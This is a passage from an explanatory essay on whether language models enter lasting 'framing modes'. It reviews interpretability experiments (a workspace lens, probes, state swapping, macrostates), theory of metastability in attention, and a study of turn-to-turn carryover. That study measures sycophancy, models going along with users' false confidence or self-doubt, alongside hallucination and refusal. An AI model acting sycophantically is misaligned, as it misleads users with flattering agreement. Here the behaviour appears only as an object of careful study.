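Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and position *t*. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves a general tendency to produce a word sooner or later. The average, combined with the step that turns the final layer into scores for each token, gives one direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. The "J-space" is the set of activations that can be formed by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

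The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so they were bound to be connected to what the model says, but the size of the effect is striking. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into two parts, and the part inside the J-space held only 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced that part with the corresponding part for another concept, the new concept was among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the other part.

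The other four workspace properties they tested do not follow so directly from how they built the lens:

- Control by instruction. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" became the top reading of the lens. Telling it to ignore a concept produced weaker readings, but still stronger ones than not mentioning the concept at all. People told not to think of a white bear have the same trouble.
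- Reasoning. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered 8. After a swap of "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Swaps of this kind succeeded on 70% of a set of 50 questions, and on 54% in the smaller model Haiku 4.5.
- Flexible use. Replacing France with China should change the answers about the country's capital, language and continent all at once. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.
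- Selectivity. While the model was processing a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish.

In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position. Accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero in the most severe version, while the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

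The capacity of the J-space is harder to compare with that of human working memory. About 25 directions are active at a time, but many of them belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any moment across all the relevant layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache suggest thinking of the contents as a single "state of mind" or "context" instead of dozens of separate items. This is close to what a framing state would have to be, though the contents did not last in these lists. When the words switched from animals to colours, the animal words disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

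There is also some evidence of competition. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations followed the mixture smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Workspace theory predicts such a sudden transition, called ignition. Dehaene and Naccache had said that the work did not fully demonstrate ignition. They describe this later experiment as pointing to limited capacity, but leave open whether the limits resemble human ones.

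### What the critics accept

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). All three are favourable overall, but two raise doubts that matter for framing.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, distinguish between a set of accessible representations, a unified stream of them, and a full workspace that connects specialised modules. They think the evidence for a set is strong and the evidence for a stream is suggestive. In a mere set, the representations that help with arithmetic might become accessible by one mechanism and those that help with creative writing by another, with little influence on each other. The distinction matters because a frame is holistic. Seeing a colleague as a bulldozer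 changes how we see many things about them at once, and a mere set would not explain this, since changing one member need not affect the rest.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried the method with two collaborators on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. Other results were weaker. Swaps had little effect on what the model reported, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model was less capable. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate one. This could mean that the representations of related concepts, such as France and Paris, are so similar that changing one partly changes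 the other. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against that explanation in that model. The general finding has support beyond Anthropic's models, but the figures for Sonnet 4.5 can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, that some of its readings make no sense, and that it lists concepts without showing how they relate. For example, it cannot show whether a roof matters because of the rents or whether the roof and the rents are merely both present. This is a serious gap for studying frames, because much of a frame consists of such relations.

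### Whether this is the missing selection

In the most relevant experiment, the model received the same passage after two different questions. One asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective. The other asked what part of speech the next word would be. The model answered both correctly, so it must have used the grammatical information both times. But "adjective" appeared in the lens readings, at three positions in the passage, only when the question asked for the part of speech. Changing the task had changed which information was available for report. Goldenberg and Gross object that a model undergoes no sustained shift in how it weighs incoming information. Here a shift did occur and covered several words, although the question that caused it was still in the context.

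Attention heads seem to help distribute what has been selected. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 1% of the heads in the relevant layers are especially good at copying J-space content from one position to another. When they inserted a concept into the activations, the model reported it in 54% of trials. This rate fell to 9% when they switched off these heads, but did not fall when they switched off randomly chosen heads instead. Butlin and colleagues do not consider this conclusive evidence of a unified stream, because the scores used to identify the heads are averages and each head might carry only part of the J-space.

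None of this explains how information gets into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say that some analogue of attentional selection seems to be at work, but that they have not identified the mechanism. Their work shows the result of that selection, which attention weights alone cannot reveal.

### What carries over to framing

The idea that context changes how much each fact counts applies well to language models. The attention formula makes this possible, and the two-question experiment shows that a change of task can affect what a model has ready to report. One example from ordinary text resembles a frame more closely. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions while the model read about an imaging technique, it stayed fluent but lost track of whether the passage was treating the technique as medical diagnosis or as physics. This was a single example, and the lost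 information could equally have been a belief about the topic.

The idea that a frame hides information applies poorly to language models. When people attend to one thing, they have less attention for others, so psychologists can test for neglect by asking what someone remembers. A model that gave a house's dark kitchen almost no weight when valuing the house can still retrieve that detail from the context if asked about it next. Perfect recall is therefore no evidence against a frame in a model. A better test is whether the kitchen affects the valuation.

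A framing state also might not show up in the J-space. Volokhovych proposes that cadence and an institutional tone trigger the modes he describes, and a model can follow a style without using the J-space, as it did when it continued in Spanish after the swap. A mode that works this way could change the tone and caution of many answers while the lens showed nothing unusual.

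## Finding a mode and ruling out the wording of the prompt

A mode that does not show up in the J-space may still be detectable elsewhere in the activations. An experimenter can look for it without knowing its form in advance, by comparing the activations on texts that present the same content in two framings. But the texts also differ in wording, and almost any change of wording changes the activations. Most of the work is therefore in showing that the difference in activations reflects more than the difference in wording.

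### The procedure

1. Take several pieces of content, such as descriptions of houses, and write each one in two framings.
2. Run every text through the model and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. Experimenters often choose the last token of the prompt, because it can draw on everything before it.
3. Subtract the average activation in one framing from the average in the other, or train a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts the framing from the activations.
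4. Test the result on framings and topics that played no part in step 3.
5. Intervene: add the difference to the activations, or replace some of them, and see whether the answers change.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose three houses give the following vectors.

| | As an investment | As a home |
|---|---|---|
| House 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
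| House 2 | (5, 3) | (2, 4) |
| House 3 | (6, 5) | (3, 6) |
| Mean | (5, 3) | (2, 4) |

The difference of means is *v* = (5, 3) − (2, 4) = (3, −1). The houses differ a good deal, but each appears in both columns, so those differences cancel.

To classify a new text, the experimenter multiplies its vector by *v*, entry by entry, and adds the results. The point halfway between the two means, (3.5, 3.5), scores 10.5 − 3.5 = 7, so a new text at (4, 2), which scores 12 − 2 = 10, falls on the investment side. To steer the model, the experimenter adds *v* to an activation. This moves House 1, described as a home, from (1, 2) to (4, 1), its vector under the investment framing. Real data are less tidy because a framing moves each text by a different amount. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, which are directions for the character a model presents, come from the same kind of subtraction.

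A probe usually takes the form

P(investment) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, σ turns any number into a probability, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the predictions fit the labelled examples. This can pick up differences that the means miss, but it can also fit accidents. In a space with *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can separate *d* + 1 points however they are labelled, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. With 4,096 entries per activation and a few hundred texts, a probe could reach 100% on its training texts even if a coin toss had decided the labels. Only its accuracy on new texts is informative.

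### What each control catches

| Control | What the experimenter does | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count baseline | Trains a classifier on the words of the prompts, without the activations | Crediting the model with a state when its prompts merely contain telltale words |
| Shuffled text | Scrambles the words or sentences of the framing passage | Attributing to the passage as a whole what its vocabulary does in any order |
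| Neutral text of equal length | Puts an unrelated passage of the same length in its place | Attributing to the framing what any long passage would do |
| Held-out framings | Tests the probe on a framing absent from its training | Mistaking the stock phrases of a few framings for something they share |
| Random labels | Assigns the labels by chance and trains again | Reporting a score that comes from a flaw in the test |
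| Random directions of equal size | Adds a random vector as long as the real one | Attributing to the direction what any disturbance of that size would do |

In the example, the last control could use the vector (1, 3), which has the same length as *v*, √10. It is at right angles to *v*, so adding it to an activation changes the score by 3 − 3 = 0. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to *v*. If random vectors change the answers as much as *v* does, there is no reason to think that *v* has anything to do with framing.

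Held-out topics are as important as held-out framings, since a mode is supposed to affect unrelated tasks. A direction that an experimenter finds using prompts about houses might only represent property prices. To count as a mode, it would also have to work for topics such as medicines or job offers.

### Volokhovych's target, control and shuffle

Volokhovych's design combines several of these controls. Version 3 of *Modern large language models* lists experiments on the open model Gemma 3 12B that compare a target context with a control and a shuffled one. It also lists four directions, or axes: a full axis, a content axis, an order axis, and an order axis with the suffix "orth". The description gives no formulas for them, but the names suggest the following construction, where *T*, *C* and *S* are the mean activations after the target, control and shuffled passages:

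full = *T* − *C*

content = *S* − *C*

order = *T* − *S*

The content and order axes add up to the full axis. Suppose *C* = (1, 1), *S* = (4, 1) and *T* = (5, 3). The full shift is then (4, 2), of which (3, 0) is content and (1, 2) is order. The order axis points partly along the content axis, and removing that part leaves (0, 2), which is orthogonal to content. The shuffled passage contains the same words as the target but doesn't move the activations in this direction, so the words alone can't explain a shift along it.

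The model might also be responding only to the fact that the target passage makes sense and the scrambled one doesn't. Any coherent passage would then differ from its scrambled version in much the same way. An experimenter could check this by scrambling the control passage too. If the gap between control and scrambled control looks like the gap between target and scrambled target, the order axis measures coherence rather than a particular frame.

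Version 2 of *Modern large language models* also lists a leave-one-question-out test, in which the experimenter builds the axis from all the questions but one and measures how far the remaining question moves along it. This test can detect an axis that fits only the questions used to build it, but if the same passage comes before every question, it can't detect an axis that fits only that passage.

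Version 2 also lists random baselines, and version 3 includes scripts for steering the model along the orthogonal axis, so the archive covers nearly the whole procedure. Volokhovych writes in the abstract that the effects survive neutral relabelling and are concentrated in the later layers. But neither description gives figures, so a reader can't tell how clearly the experiments support this or whether the real axis did better than a random one. Someone else could work this out from the raw measurements in the archive.

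### A test with mental-health prompts

Some published figures show how much of an apparent mode can come from wording. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) tested whether models respond differently to the same worry when it is framed differently. They gave seven fairly small open models 653 sets of prompts, each with a plain version and five reframed ones. In one set, a person feels emotionally unsettled and doesn't know what to make of it. The documentation version turns this into a clinical note that begins "Patient reports", and the institutional version adds that the conversation takes place in a mental health support setting.

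Bedoui and her co-authors then labelled each response as restrained or interpretive, depending on how much the model read into the message beyond what the person had mentioned. In Gemma 9B, the share of interpretive responses rose from 0.35 for the plain version to 0.96 for the documentation version. Across all the models, the documentation framing multiplied the odds of an interpretive response by about six, while the institutional framing had no detectable effect. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. Its main text gives 0.63 where the appendix gives 0.96, and one sentence describes the documentation rate as lower, which contradicts the paper's own regression.

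They also trained a classifier on the words and word pairs in the prompts, giving more weight to the distinctive ones. Without using any activations, it predicted the type of response with a score of 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the model. The words "Patient reports" identify the documentation framing, which usually leads to an interpretive response, so the words alone are enough to predict the response. A probe that scored 0.9 on the same prompts would be no evidence of a mode, because the activations also carry information about the words.

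Probes trained on five of the six versions and tested on the remaining one scored lower, between 0.73 and 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and probes with random labels scored 0.50 to 0.52. These scores, though lower, are better evidence for a mode, because a probe can't rely on the stock phrases of a framing it wasn't trained on. It has to use something that framing shares with the others.

The evidence is still modest. Bedoui and colleagues don't report how well the word classifier did on held-out framings. It might also have scored above chance there, since all six versions describe the same worry in overlapping words. They also recorded the activations at the last token of the response, so the probe may have picked up the style of the finished response and not a state that led to it. Recording at the end of the prompt would have avoided this. Their breakdown by depth gives lower scores,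 mostly between 0.52 and 0.69, and the paper includes no explanation for the gap.

The versions don't all carry the same information either. The liability version adds a fear that the feeling could affect the person's relationships and daily life, and a clinical note implies that a professional is writing. A model that responds differently may therefore be reacting to what the wording implies, which is the leakage problem from the human experiments.

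Bedoui and her co-authors also tried steering the models toward restraint, using the difference between activations for restrained and interpretive responses. They tested each model on 50 prompts. Steering at moderate strengths reduced interpretive responses in several models, most clearly in Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5B, without making many more responses weak or disengaged. At higher strengths, the effect partly reversed in several models. They report no comparison with random directions, so other disturbances of the same size might have had a similar effect.

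### Swapping the state

A better way to rule out wording is to keep the text the same and change only the activations. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in *StateSwap*. In the support prompt, they ask the model to reason step by step and pick the correct options. In the elimination prompt, they ask it to pick the wrong ones. The question, options and answer key are the same in both. They tested two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B, on 4,607 English questions from 17 subjects and 1,015 Chinese medical questions.

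Gao and his co-authors ended each prompt with a new token, STATE. The models had never seen it in training, so it had no learned meaning, and any difference between its vectors in the two prompts had to come from the text before it. They padded the instructions to equal length so that the token had the same position in both. In Qwen, the token's vectors for the two framings were mixed together in layer 1, clearly separate in layer 11 and less separate in layer 27. When they assigned the framing labels at random, ten times, the separation stayed low at every depth.

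They used 50 questions from outside the test set to find the layers with the clearest separation, which were 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM. For each test question, they then saved the vectors from one prompt and put them into the other:

*s*ₖ(support) ← *s*ₖ(elimination), for every chosen layer *k*

They also did the reverse. They kept the rest of the prompt the same, and the model always chose the highest-scoring token, so its output involved no randomness.

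In 14% to 27% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions, the swap changed how many wrong options the model ruled out. Answers could have changed more often than that, because a model can switch from one option to another without changing this number. The accuracies below are percentages before and after the swap. Overlap is the number of questions the model got right under both framings, divided by the number it got right under at least one.

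| | Support prompt | Elimination prompt | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English questions | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen, medical questions | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM, English questions | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM, medical questions | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

Every figure went up, possibly because each run combined the framing in its text with the framing in the swapped vectors and benefited from both. If the swap had made the model answer under each prompt exactly as it normally does under the other, the two sets of correct answers would have traded places and their overlap would have stayed the same. On the medical questions, a vote that combined ordinary support and elimination runs brought Qwen to 80.2%, about the same as a support prompt with swapped vectors. A vote that combined the swapped runs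 reached 81.6%. Gao and colleagues take this difference, about 14 questions, as evidence that swapping does more than voting.

Their controls rule out several simpler explanations. Adding the token by itself made almost no difference. When the experimenters ranked the four answer letters by the model's scores, Qwen got 885 of the medical questions right with the token and 882 without it, and GLM got 810 with it and 812 without. Replacing the vectors with zeros, or with random vectors typical of that token, disrupted the responses much more than the swap did, so the model was sensitive to what the vectors contained. On a scale where 1 means identical, the typical similarity to the original response was 0.66 with zeros, 0.62 with random vectors and 0.88 with the swap.

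But the swapped vectors came from the same question, while a random vector has no particular connection with it. The comparison therefore shows that it matters which question a vector comes from, but not that the framing matters. A better test would swap vectors between two differently worded support prompts for the same question. If that changed as many answers as the original swap, the framing would not be responsible. Gao and his co-authors had two wordings for each framing but report no such test.

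The successful swap shows that these vectors influence the answers, since the answers changed while the text stayed the same. A probe can't show this, because a model may carry information that it never uses. The swap doesn't show that the state is global, because it affected only one token in one kind of task. When Gao and his co-authors left out the new token and made the same swap at the last ordinary word of the prompt, the responses hardly changed (a typical similarity of 0.98). The swap also doesn't show that the state lasts, because that has to be measured over several turns and each run ended after one response.

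It doesn't show anything like a belief either. The two prompts give the model different tasks, and the vectors may only encode which task to do. This is more like the task sets of Rogers and Monsell, whose participants switched between letters and digits, than like an opinion about the question. Gao and his co-authors chose this contrast because others were less controlled. When they compared Chinese instructions with English ones, for example, the difference was visible from the early layers to the late ones, probably because nearly every word had changed. The support and elimination prompts differ by only a word or so, but that word also tells the model which task to do.

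They also tried the average difference between the two framings as a steering direction, without the added token. On the medical questions, they compared it with a direction based on the difference between right and wrong answer letters. When they pushed GLM away from the support framing at moderate strength, its accuracy averaged 69.7% across layers, compared with 48.9% for the answer-letter direction. When they reversed the push, both gave about 74%. They note that higher accuracy here means the intervention did less damage, not that it controls the model better.

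### Recognising a frame and adopting one

Asghari and Nenno looked for frames that are closer to what Camp calls a perspective. The linguist George Lakoff argues that people think of the nation as a family, and that their politics depends on whether they picture a strict father or a nurturing parent. Asghari and Nenno used causal tracing to search for both frames in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about how misbehaviour is met in one of the frames, which the sentence named. The expected completion was punishment for "strict father" and empathy for "nurturing parent". They then replaced the frame's name with random noise, so that the model no longer gave the expected answer, and restored the original activations one at a time. The answer returned when they restored activations at the last token of the frame's name in the early layers, or at the last token of the prompt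 in the later layers.

Asghari and Nenno next trained probes at layer 17 to distinguish stories that evoke one of the frames from stories that evoke neither. Using five of the 4,096 entries in each activation, the probes scored 0.94 for the strict father and 0.88 for the nurturing parent on held-out stories, on a measure where 1 is perfect. With a single entry, the scores were 0.81 and 0.88. These scores are high for so few entries, but each group had only about 39 stories, and a fifth of them were used for testing, so one or two stories could change a score noticeably. Asghari and Nenno had removed the words "strict" and "nurturing", but they warn that the probe may still have detected shortcuts such as authority or care. The word "father" appeared in every strict-father story. They report no word-count baseline and did not try steering.

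Even with better controls, these experiments would not show whether the model adopts a frame or only recognises it. A historian can recognise a strict-father argument in an old speech and explain what it recommends without thinking that way herself. The tracing experiment had the model work out what follows from a named frame, and the probes sorted stories by the frame they evoke. Both results could occur if the model represents the frame only as part of what a text is about. To test for adoption, an experimenter could have the model read one of the stories and then ask it for advice on something the story doesn't mention, such as how a shop should treat late payments. If the advice became harsher, and changing the same entries in the activations undid this, the frame would be affecting how the model handles other matters.

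### Starting without a contrast

In all of these studies, the researchers chose two framings and looked for the difference, so they could only find differences that they had put into the prompts. The macrostates in Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, come from the opposite approach. They recorded a model's activations at a middle layer as it worked, and trained a small network, the encoder *f*, to compress them into 128 numbers. A second network, *g*, had to predict the next macrostate from the current one. Training reduced the error

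error = ‖ *g*(*f*(*xₜ*)) − *f̄*(*xₜ*₊₁) ‖

where *xₜ* stands for the activations up to token *t*, and *f̄* is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The slow copy helps to prevent the encoder from producing the same numbers for every text, which would make prediction trivially easy.

A good macrostate should contain most of the information needed to predict the next one, so that the full activations add little. In every combination of model and dataset that Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried, the macrostates predicted their own successors on new texts better than raw activations and several other summaries did.

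Ustaomeroglu and Qu then sorted the macrostates of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, into 12 groups while it solved mathematics problems. Another language model named the groups from sample passages. In one solution, the model restated the problem, worked through a long stretch of algebra, repeatedly stopping to question its steps, tried out some values and wrote up the answer. The groups followed these phases, although nobody had labelled the phases beforehand. When the same sorting was applied to raw activations, the groups switched at seemingly arbitrary points and mostly reflected individual words. Steering the model toward particular macrostates also changed how it solved problems.

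This is the best evidence here that a model has coarse states that reflect more than the prompt's wording, because it doesn't come from comparing two versions of a prompt. But checking a calculation is an activity that a person can do within any frame. The groups would look more like frames if one of them appeared in unrelated tasks and changed which facts counted in each.

The method also favours states that change slowly, because these are the easiest to predict. The encoder receives all the activations from the start of the text up to the current token, so its input is almost the same from one token to the next. This overlap may explain some of the macrostates' steadiness, even if the model's own processing changes more quickly.

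## Measuring whether the mode persists and how it ends

A mode present in one answer may be gone by the next. To call a mode metastable, an experimenter must compare how long it lasts with how fast the model otherwise changes, over a stretch of conversation in which the mode could have ended.

### Two meanings of "metastable"

The term comes from the physical sciences. Hancock, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Metastability demystified*, trace it to an early report on a solution holding more sodium nitrate than it could keep dissolved indefinitely. The solution took longer to reach its stable state than its relaxation time, which is the time a system normally needs to settle. Supercooled water behaves in a similar way, staying liquid below 0 °C and then freezing abruptly. In this sense, a state is metastable if

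time to leave the state ≫ time to settle into it

Neuroscientists now mostly use "metastable" in a different sense. A system with several attractors is multistable, and it stays in one of them until noise knocks it out. A metastable system, as Hancock and colleagues use the word, has regions that pull it in from some directions and push it out in others. They compare this to a children's slide that is nearly flat in places, where the child slows almost to a stop but then moves on without a push. They also warn that the usual measures of metastability in brain recordings can't distinguish a metastable system from a multistable one. *A unified framework of metastability in neuroscience* (2023) finds several disagreements within the field about what the word means and proposes a general definition to settle them.

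In a language model, these two senses correspond to different ways for a mode to end. Suppose a model turns cautious after reading a legal notice. If the caution lapses after six turns of small talk, the mode has ended by itself, as on the slide. If it continues until the user says something that ends it, the model is more like a multistable system. Volokhovych reports that modes persist through neutral turns, which is consistent with both senses, and his claim requires only the physical one.

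### Layers and turns

Which changes count as ordinary depends on whether time is measured in the layers that process one token or in the turns of a conversation. The two scales are easy to confuse because mathematicians have proved that metastable behavior occurs in transformers, but their proofs are about layers.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, replace the layer number with a continuous time *t* and treat each token's vector as a point on a sphere. The points move according to

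d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *P* · Σ*ⱼ* *Aᵢⱼ* · *xⱼ*

*Aᵢⱼ* = exp(β *xᵢ* · *xⱼ*) / Σ*ₘ* exp(β *xᵢ* · *xₘ*)

The *A* terms are attention shares, as in a real attention head, except that the vectors serve as both queries and keys. *P* removes any movement that would take a point off the sphere. Each point therefore moves toward a weighted average of all the points, in which nearby ones count most, and β determines how much more they count. At β = 4, a point in the same direction gets about 55 times the share of a point at right angles, and at β = 9 about 8,100 times. Points that start close together soon merge, while distant groups hardly attract each other.

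Geshkovski and his co-authors prove that if the points start in well-separated groups, each group shrinks almost to a single point and then stays near its starting place until at least

*T* = (ε / *n*) · exp((1 − α) · β)

where *n* is the number of tokens, ε measures how wide the groups are, and α is the greatest similarity between points in different groups (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles). With ten tokens, ε = 0.01, α = 0 and β = 20, the groups last for at least 485,000 units of time. One unit corresponds roughly to one layer, so no real network would be deep enough for them to merge. In a simulation with five tokens and β = 4, two groups had formed by about time 9 and held until about time 356.

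This is metastability in the physical sense, but in a very simplified model. The model has one attention head, uses the same weights in every layer, and omits the feed-forward layers that make up much of a real transformer. It also lets tokens attend to later tokens, unlike the models discussed here.

Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, remove that last simplification. In one of their simulations, 200 tokens gathered into seven clusters by time 150, and the clusters hardly moved until at least time 500. They prove only that a token far enough from all earlier ones stays almost still for a long time, and that the other tokens gather around such tokens if these centres are held fixed. They don't bound how long the gathering takes, so the centres might drift away first, and they acknowledge that this falls short of proving metastable clustering.

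Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) extend these results in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*. They prove that tokens end up in two opposite clusters, even if the weights change from layer to layer. The proof applies in the limit of infinitely many layers and requires a symmetric value matrix (the one that determines what a head passes on) whose largest eigenvalue, its strongest stretching factor, is positive. They suggest that a token can get stuck between the two clusters if the weights change quickly enough with depth.

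Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, shows that tokens need not settle. Many of the clustering proofs rely on a symmetry between the query, key and value matrices, which guarantees that tokens always move toward a resting state. Training doesn't impose this symmetry. Without it, even three tokens can circle forever, and his simulations give strong evidence of chaos, in which tiny differences in the tokens' starting positions grow rapidly. Finding out whether a trained model's tokens form lasting clusters therefore requires measurements of that model.

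Even a proof for a full-size transformer would not show that modes last from turn to turn. A token's pass through the layers ends when the program picks the next token, and the new token starts at the first layer from its own input vector. The clusters also differ from modes because they are groups of words within one text whose vectors have become alike, whereas a mode has to recur across texts.

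### Carryover from one answer to the next

The most direct evidence about turns comes from Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested carryover, the influence of behaviour in one turn on behaviour in the next, for three behaviours:

- Hallucination, which here means any wrong answer to a factual question.
- Refusal to answer a harmful or sensitive request.
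- Sycophancy, in two versions. In one, the user gives a correct answer but claims to be bad at the subject. In the other, the user gives a wrong answer and claims to be an expert. The model is sycophantic if it goes along with the user's self-doubt or false confidence.

Simhi and her co-authors used six sets of questions and three open models (Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and LLaMA 3.1 8B). For each model and question set, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns. Every conversation opened with an example exchange, and each later question was close in meaning to the one before. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so its answers involved no randomness. A program labelled each response as showing the behaviour or not by checking for telltale phrases or correct answers. The researchers checked 900 of these labels by hand, and 6.5% were wrong.

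They then treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The two probabilities that matter are the chance that the behaviour continues once it has occurred and the chance that its absence continues. Their sum is the trace of the chain's transition matrix:

trace = P(present next | present now) + P(absent next | absent now)

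If the last answer makes no difference, the trace is 1. For example, a model that refuses 70% of requests regardless of its last answer has a trace of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A trace of 2 would mean the model never switches between refusing and complying.

The mean trace over the six question sets was 1.31. It was highest for refusal, at nearly 1.6, and lowest for hallucination, at about 1.1. Simhi and her co-authors also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the hallucination and sycophancy questions, where the traces ran from 0.99 to 1.40, much like those of the open models. They left out the refusal questions because these services have their own filters, so the strongest effect remains untested in closed models.

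### How quickly the influence fades

On SORRY-Bench, one of the two refusal sets, the models refused again after 90% of refusals and complied again after 67% of the requests they had complied with. The chance of a refusal is therefore 0.90 after a refusal and 0.33 after compliance, a gap of 0.57. This is the trace minus one, or the matrix's second eigenvalue, and in a Markov chain the gap shrinks by the same factor with every turn:

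gap after *n* turns = 0.57*ⁿ*

| Turns later | Chance of refusal if the model first refused | Chance if it first complied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

Both columns approach 0.77, the chain's long-run refusal rate. For hallucination, the gap falls from about 0.12 to about 0.01 after two turns.

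The length of a run of refusals depends partly on how common refusals are, so a long run is not evidence of a long memory. If each refusal has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a run lasts ten answers on average. But a model that refused 77% of requests independently of its earlier answers would still average more than four refusals per run. The gap isolates what the earlier answer adds.

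On these figures, refusal barely qualifies as metastable, if at all. Half of the gap disappears in little more than one turn, so the influence does not last much longer than a single turn. A few turns is a long time compared with tokens, but Simhi and her co-authors gave each answer a single label, so their data cannot show whether the model's state is steady within an answer or fluctuates from token to token.

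The calculation may also underestimate how long the influence lasts, because it assumes that only the latest turn matters. A test of this assumption compared a run of two or three turns that all showed the behaviour with a run in which the earliest turn did not. The earlier turns still made a difference, though a much smaller one than the latest turn. If that difference comes from the model's memory of its own behaviour, the influence fades more slowly than 0.57ⁿ.

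### When the questions are alike

The persistence may not come from memory. The questions in each conversation were similar, so a model that refuses one request for dangerous instructions would likely refuse the next even without having seen the first.

Similar questions alone can produce a high trace. Imagine a model with no carryover that refuses 90% of requests on one topic and 10% on another. Half of its conversations are about each topic. A refusal is a sign that the conversation is about the first topic, so another refusal is likely. The chance of a second refusal is

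(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 0.82

The chance that compliance continues is also 0.82, which gives a trace of 1.64, higher than any figure in the study, although this model does not use its history. It would even seem to have a longer memory, because each earlier answer gives further evidence of the topic. The latest turn would appear to change the chance of refusal by 0.64, the turn before it by 0.39 and the one before that by 0.08.

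Simhi and colleagues ran two relevant checks. In one, they shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated. In the other, which used only LLaMA, they compared answers to the same question after different histories. The table gives the trace for the main experiment and both checks. In the second check, the trace is the sum of the same two probabilities.

| Question set | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Fixed question, LLaMA only |
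|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (hallucination) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA (hallucination) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| SORRY-Bench (refusal) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer (refusal) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Shuffling removed most of the effect. On shuffled refusal questions, the gap between the two histories was 0.09 or less after one turn and under 0.01 after two. The authors think this is because carryover depends on a coherent conversation, but the results would look the same if most of the original effect had come from similar questions. Under either explanation, the results count against a lasting mode in Volokhovych's sense, because a mode is supposed to influence unrelated tasks.

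The fixed-question test better distinguishes between the two explanations. The paper describes its results as consistent with the main ones, and every sum is above 1. The table seems to swap the labels of the two probabilities, but this does not affect the sums. However, the refusal sums exceed 1 by only 0.17 and 0.05, compared with 0.57 and 0.59 in the main experiment. This comparison is rough because the main figures average three models, but it suggests that much of the apparent carryover in refusal came from the questions. The sycophancy results changed less, and the sum when the user was wrong was almost the same as in the main experiment.

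Simhi and her co-authors selected this sample too. They cut each set from 5,000 questions to 200 so that questions would recur, and kept only those that had appeared after both kinds of history. Such questions may not be typical. The table gives no margins of error, so a sum of 1.03 might be due to chance. Even when the question is the same, the earlier conversations differ in wording and subject as well as in the model's behaviour.

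An appendix gives a more direct idea of how often history matters. It reports how many repeated questions LLaMA responded to in both ways, showing the behaviour in one conversation but not in another. In the conversations with similar questions, this happened for 9% to 16% of the questions on hallucination and refusal, and for 16% and 33% of those on sycophancy. Since the model chose its words without randomness, something in the earlier text must have changed its response. But for most questions, the response was the same every time.

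Carryover therefore seems real but modest, and clearest for sycophancy. It could occur without a persistent internal mode, because the earlier answers are still in the text, and the model may be copying their wording or inferring from them what kind of conversation it is in.

### The angle between the two states

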